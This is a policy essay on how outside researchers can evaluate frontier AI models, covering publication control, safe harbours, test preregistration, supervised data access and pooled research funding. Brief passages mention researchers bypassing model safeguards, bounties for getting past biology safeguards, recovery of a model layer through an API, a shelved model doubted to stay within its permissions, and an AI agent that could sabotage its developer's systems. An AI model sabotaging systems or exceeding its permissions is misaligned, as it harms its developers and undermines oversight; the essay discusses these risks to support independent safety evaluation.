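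Control over publication varies by agreement. OpenAI had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Sato, a METR employee, later listed what was removed, including details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said none of the deletions affected the conclusions.

Anthropic could have blocked an October 2026 review of another part of its risk report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The company did not block the review or delete anything from it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that, under the newer arrangement for METR's embedded team, Anthropic gave up the right to block publication but can still require some deletions.

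OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but makes it harder for Apollo to use an employee's account of something the company didn't record.

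Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR discloses the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees.

METR's reviews are evidence against the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The November review was also critical. Gyges is right, though, that METR lacks authority. It can tell the public that Anthropic is wrong, but it can't make the company change anything, and Anthropic can decide not to invite it back.

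### Researchers without an invitation

Uninvited researchers can publish without anyone's approval, but they may lose their accounts. Under Anthropic's usage policy, for example, users need prior authorisation before they bypass a model's safeguards to get harmful output, and researchers often have to do this to test whether the safeguards work. Licences once caused a similar problem by keeping scientists from studying genetically modified seed.

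Companies can cut off an outside tester's access, as Midjourney did to the artist Reid Southen. In the winter of 2023–24, Southen, working with the psychologist Gary Marcus, found that Midjourney's image generator would produce near copies of film frames. The company suspended his account, and then the new ones he opened to continue the tests.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for external researchers. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, protect users' privacy and report dangerous flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Companies object that any criminal could claim to be a researcher. The paper therefore suggests that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or that companies offer an independent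 appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting safe harbours.

Several AI companies now pay for reports of safety flaws as well as ordinary software bugs, and they give researchers in these schemes permission to attack the model. But the schemes usually cover only the flaws the company is interested in. To take part in OpenAI's 2025 bounties for getting past its biology safeguards, researchers also had to sign a confidentiality agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty schemes for many companies, published a standard promise that companies can adopt to protect good-faith AI research.

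In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main problems, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' terms of service rather than from that law.

### What company safety research leaves out

Outside researchers matter more because companies don't study every important safety question themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

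Companies had increasingly focused their research on work done before release, especially making models follow their developers' intentions and testing them. Their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. The study found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasive or addictive features, false statements and copyright.

Some of this may reflect what companies choose to publish, since a company could study addictive features and keep the results private. A count of papers also doesn't measure how much research a topic needs. But research on several of the neglected topics could expose a company to lawsuits or reduce its revenue, and outsiders can't easily study them because companies hold the records of how people use their products. Usage was also among the weakest areas in the transparency index. Strauss and colleagues recommend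 giving outside researchers access to these data. The embedded evaluations announced in 2026 mostly concern models being trained or used inside the company, so they won't provide that access.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must generally have qualified outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.

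After release, the companies must also give some independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing in good faith or publishing what they find, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. These rules go further than any company's voluntary promise, but they protect only people the company has accepted as evaluators.

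The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues interpret its three standards of appropriateness as three levels of access. On their reading, a company could meet the lowest standard, "best practice", by letting evaluators send questions to the model and telling them very little about it. They suggest reserving this level for minor updates and low-risk models, and giving full white-box access when a release depends on the results or a model is far more capable than earlier ones.

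California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must disclose how much outsiders helped assess its catastrophic risks, but they can comply by stating that no outsider tested it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. In 2024, the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required yearly independent audits.

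Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its pilot is part of meeting that pledge. Mowshowitz notes that nobody forced OpenAI to set up the pilot.

### Security, and the gap between insiders and outsiders

Developers have good reasons to limit some kinds of access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Even modest access can reveal secrets. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the detailed outputs of OpenAI's API to recover the entire final layer of two older models for less than $20 each. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry useful knowledge from one to another.

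Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after an evaluation ends. Google supported their study, and AI companies took part in the workshops behind it, but evaluators' own experience shows the risks are real. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

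These dangers are a better reason to set careful conditions on access than to refuse it. A company can have evaluators work in its own offices, give them accounts that expire, and let them run tests on a model's internal activity without letting them copy the weights. If a company has 1,000 employees with access to a model and adds 200 equally trustworthy outsiders, the risk of a leak rises by about a fifth. That would be a large increase for some secrets and a small one for others. Security is a much weaker reason to stop a researcher from testing a public product.

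*Model access for third-parties* argues that limited access will leave outside researchers further behind, because they need the best models to do research as well as to study them. It notes that in late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price, and predicts that government involvement will lengthen the delay before release.

A fixed delay in outside researchers' access to new models can do more damage as AI improves. The essay uses a forecast in which the best internal models make software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while models three months older make it about twice as fast. Insiders would then be 1.4 times as fast as outsiders. By February 2029, the forecast speedups are 84 times and 9 times, so the same three-month delay would make insiders more than nine times as fast as outsiders.

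These figures are guesses about a future in which AI progress keeps accelerating. According to the essay, they probably overstate the gap, since outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less than it does programming. But METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled makes the basic argument more plausible than it was in June.

Researchers who are allowed to study a model may not be allowed to use it for other work. METR has examined several companies' best internal models, but its staff may not be able to use those models for their other research. Most university researchers can neither study nor use a model until it is released.

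## Which remedies from older industries could work for AI safety research

In older industries, five measures helped outsiders check or build on company research. The FDA saw trial results before a drug went on sale, public registries listed trials in advance, and some companies let researchers read confidential records under supervision. DuPont and the seed companies changed their licences to permit independent study, and chip companies pooled money for university research. Each measure depended on its own conditions, and only some of those conditions hold in AI.

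### A regulator that sees the data before release

Drug companies give the FDA complete trial data because they can't sell a drug without the agency's approval. The United States began requiring approval before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a medicine killed more than 100 people (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*).

No American agency has that power over AI models. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The White House has said that overseeing models would have "chilling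 effects on free speech and innovation".

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's. When he said so in October, OpenAI had just shelved its newest model because its own tests raised doubts about whether the model would obey users and stay within its permissions, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). That may have been the right decision, but outsiders can't tell how close the models already on sale came to failing the same tests.

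OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory testing of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. Companies would have to disclose the findings and their response, but CAISI could not stop a release, and a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and equipment. For example, if CAISI had one team that needed a month per model, and five developers each released six models a year, the team could test 12 of the 30 models and the other 18 would be released untested.

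In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger draft bill that would let the government block a model it judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the AI policy analyst Dean Ball warning that the classified testing in the June order could accidentally become a licensing system in practice.

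The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would use private verifiers instead of approval. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier and let it see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

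The developers would still be the verifiers' customers. Brundage and colleagues, who also favour private auditors, cite Enron as a warning of what happens when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. An AI verifier could hardly avoid relying on a few clients, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five leading developers. The institute suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly public report on the verifiers' independence, which could expose their reliance on developers but not remove it. Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that could do such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal too.

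Approval also achieves little if the regulator accepts weak evidence. By December 2025 the FDA had cleared 1,357 medical devices that use AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found registered prospective trials for only 34 of them, and studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions for only three. One reason is that a manufacturer can often get clearance by showing that its device resembles an older one.

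Outsiders could gain a lot if developers had to submit their results to the government, even if the government had no veto. Turner and colleagues found the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a complete set of files. Congress could require developers to send CAISI every result from their dangerous-capability tests, including tests of models they abandon, and require CAISI to publish a list. But the government would have to fine developers that withhold results, and the FDA has never fined anyone for late trial results.

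### Registering tests before running them

Trial registration worked because the leading journals acted together and because trials are hard to run in secret. AI developers publish safety results in their own reports, so journal editors cannot reject them. Large customers could apply similar pressure instead. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation. A government could also refuse to count any test the developer did not register beforehand.

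*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need registration more than expensive ones do, although some researchers think it is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Suppose a model's answers vary by chance, and it scores above a danger threshold in 80 per cent of runs. A company that runs the test once will probably get a score above the threshold. If it runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one run falls below the threshold is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, and the company can publish only that run.

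Registration might also discourage the unplanned exploration that has produced some of the field's best findings, although researchers could still publish unexpected results if they identified them as unpredicted. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls for compulsory registration of AI experiments, but acknowledges that researchers in other fields found it stressful and slow. AI conferences and journals don't require registration, though some researchers do it voluntarily. *Frontier Lag* (2026) registered its audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, and lists where it departed from the plan.

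*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion about a model's safety. For full credit, they must also say whether they had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

### From a filed plan to a missing result

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. Before training ends, the developer files plans for four tests with a public registry, which labels them B1 to B4. The plans follow *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting a test's purpose, methods and rules for excluding tasks before the test is built. The details of B3 are made up for this example.

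| What the developer files for B3 | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| The test measures whether the model can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure | Redefining the test after seeing the score |
| 200 questions, five attempts at each, with the model's safeguards removed | Stopping early, or counting refusals as inability |
| At 60 per cent correct, the company will treat the model as dangerous and restrict its use | Raising the threshold afterwards |
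| The company may drop a question only if two outside biologists find it faulty | Dropping questions the model answered well |
| The result is due 30 days after testing starts, even if the company abandons the model | Withholding a bad result |

The registry can't publish the questions, because they could help a criminal and the developer could train the model on the answers. An outside body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, keeps a large pool of them. The registry publishes only the pool's hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that any change to the file changes the code. When training ends, the developer files a hash of the model's weights. The institute draws 200 questions at random and runs the test only after that filing. If the questions were available earlier, the developer could run the test privately in an afternoon and register it only if it liked the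 score.

Now suppose the developer releases the model and reports scores of 41, 38 and 52 per cent from B1, B2 and B4, all below the threshold. Anyone with a copy of the registry can see the day after the deadline that B3 is overdue, just as DeVito and colleagues found overdue drug trials. The developer may have a good explanation, such as a software fault, but the institute ran the test and can say whether the explanation is true. If the exact score is too sensitive to publish, the registry can record only whether it was above the threshold.

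A test that the developer ran on its own and never registered would be harder to find. An auditor could compare the registry with the company's computing logs, which should show when staff ran large batches of questions through the model. But staff could disguise a small test as ordinary work, so outsiders would also depend on employees willing to report it. Registration also wouldn't make a developer choose difficult tests, although experts could object to an easy one before the results came in.

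### Supervised access to confidential records

Access to drug companies' records worked best when someone outside the company decided who could see them, as Yale's YODA project did for Johnson & Johnson. The familiar format of trial records also helped. AI developers have plenty of records, including test results, training logs and users' conversations, but no common way of organising them.

Technology could make supervision less clumsy than GSK's "periscope". Charnock and colleagues discuss secure enclaves, protected computing environments where an outsider can analyse a model or its data without taking a copy, but these are still too inefficient for the largest computations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise records too sensitive to show an auditor, though the auditor would have to trust the summary. Hurel and colleagues rate the security risks of six kinds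 of access, from asking a model questions to seeing its training data, so that companies can match their precautions to the risk.

The nearest legal precedent is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. It gives approved researchers a right to internal data for studying "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results, according to HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*. A platform can suggest how to provide the data, but the regulator decides, under the rules published on EUR-Lex.

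The results so far are disappointing. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the system opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven conditions, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The regulator found, among other things, that the researchers had not sufficiently shown that they were independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. Two of the researchers had taken part in a pilot for the system, so inexperience doesn't explain much of the refusal.

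By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for Big Tech data and nobody had received any, according to an official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). A delay of several months is tolerable for a study of how a platform affects teenagers over years, but it would make the data useless for checking a chatbot that the developer might replace before the data arrived.

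The law now covers one leading AI product, ChatGPT, which the European Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The label is odd, but ChatGPT can search the web and the law has no category for AI services, as Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. European researchers may therefore be able to request the usage data that developers have been slowest to disclose. It is uncertain how far this right extends beyond ChatGPT's search function, and the right doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

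Large platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits, which are long and hard to read. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets an AI assistant search these documents and cite the page. AI safety reports could go into a similar library.

### Independence by permission

Meta tried a voluntary version of supervised access during the 2020 American election. It invited outside academics to study Facebook and Instagram with its own researchers. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta let only its own staff work directly with the raw data.

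Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project independently and published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think the project should be a model for others. Unlike the academics, Meta's staff knew what data existed, so the company could influence which questions people asked.

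A later dispute showed another weakness. In one experiment, some Facebook users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the algorithm. After three months, their political attitudes had hardly changed compared with those of other users. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced news from untrustworthy sources in its ordinary feed. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the algorithm, and its results may hold only for those months.

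The embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI resemble Meta's project because the companies chose the outsiders and set the terms. Evaluators could avoid part of Meta's problem by asking for a full index of the available records before agreeing on the questions, and for a log of every change to the model during the study. Only a legal right to access would stop a company from withdrawing it.

### Licence terms that allow testing

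The new terms for DuPont's mice and for engineered seed let scientists do independent research while the companies kept their commercial income. AI companies could easily keep theirs too, because a university that tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice isn't competing for their customers.

AI researchers have less bargaining power than the scientists in those cases did. The NIH could negotiate with DuPont on behalf of much of American biology, and the entomologists complained to the agency that regulated engineered crops. AI researchers work in many fields and mostly sign up for accounts individually. A large research funder or a group of universities could negotiate for them. A standard agreement could include the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, and let researchers compare rival products and publish without the company's approval.

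Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, but only for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. That condition would help keep criminals out, though it could exclude capable people who lack institutional backing.

Companies can also reverse voluntary terms. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). An agreement with universities should therefore run for a fixed number of years. Of the five remedies, this is probably the cheapest and quickest to adopt, because it needs no new agency and doesn't require companies to reveal secret records. But like the seed agreement, it would cover only products already on the market.

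### Pooled money for universities

The Semiconductor Research Corporation lasted because chip companies needed the same graduates and basic methods, even though they competed on products. AI companies also share an interest in safety, since one company's accident could damage trust in all of them. But the chip companies chose which research to fund. If AI companies did the same, they might fund better tests for biological risks and neglect research on addictive chatbots.

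Air pollution research offers a better model. In 1980 the EPA and the vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute. They split the cost and let independent scientists choose the studies. In the 1990s industry disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and demanded its data. Harvard let a team chosen by the institute reanalyse the confidential records, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main findings. Both sides had reason to take the result seriously because neither had picked the team. Research on leaded petrol, by contrast, had depended for decades on Robert Kehoe and the companies that paid him.

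AI has small versions of this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started a joint AI Safety Fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million from several governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI has suggested that CAISI give grants to academic centres that develop evaluations.

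These sums are tiny for the industry. A thousandth of what Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI in 2025 is $380 million. More money would let universities keep supervisors and rent computers, but it wouldn't give students access to confidential models. Chip companies funded university research for decades, but students still struggled to get design kits, so an AI fund should require its members to provide models as well as cash.

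### Where AI is harder to check than drugs

A drug stays the same for decades, so its trials remain relevant. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their systems. They recommend that each finding state its assumptions and expire when those no longer hold. *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan* (Mills, 2026) reports that a British commission on AI in healthcare has proposed something similar for medical devices, with provisional approval followed by continuous monitoring. For general AI models, a developer could repeat a short set of tests after every change and the full evaluation after a large one.

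Approval before sale may also come too late, because an AI agent could sabotage its developer's systems, or somebody could steal the model, while only staff were using it. Drug law partly addresses this problem by requiring a company to apply to the FDA before it gives people a new drug, even in a trial. The agency then has 30 days to object. A law could require AI developers to give similar notice before they let a much more capable model work on their own systems. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers cover internal use, but somebody would first have to notice the danger.

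Openness is also riskier in AI safety research than in clinical trials. Careless sharing of trial data can violate patients' privacy, but it doesn't help readers carry out attacks. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack, and that details of how evaluators got past a model's filters could help other attackers. Few people will therefore see the most dangerous results, and the public will have to trust them.

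The hardest problem may be deciding what to measure. An antidepressant trial compares scores on a scale that doctors have agreed to use. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk as a serious chance of contributing, in one incident, to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Because nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophes, evaluators measure abilities, such as finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure, and then argue about how much those abilities would help a real attacker. Accident reporting also requires a definition of what must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

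### Where AI is easier

A drug trial needs many patients to average out their differences in age, health and much else. Copies of a model are identical, so a researcher can give two of them the same conversation with one sentence changed, and repeat this thousands of times. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that sentence.

Repeating a test is also cheap. At $15 per million tokens, 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each cost $300, so ten universities could repeat the same test for $3,000 in total. Tests of agents that work for hours cost far more, as do studies that pay people to attempt a task with a model's help, but even these are usually much cheaper than a drug trial.

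Open-weight models let anyone try these remedies without a company's permission. A registry could start with these models, since anyone could still check the results years later. Regulators could also use them to train staff and find out which tests give consistent results before requiring those tests of closed developers. An approval system would have to be stricter with open-weight models in one respect because, unlike a drug, a model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it.
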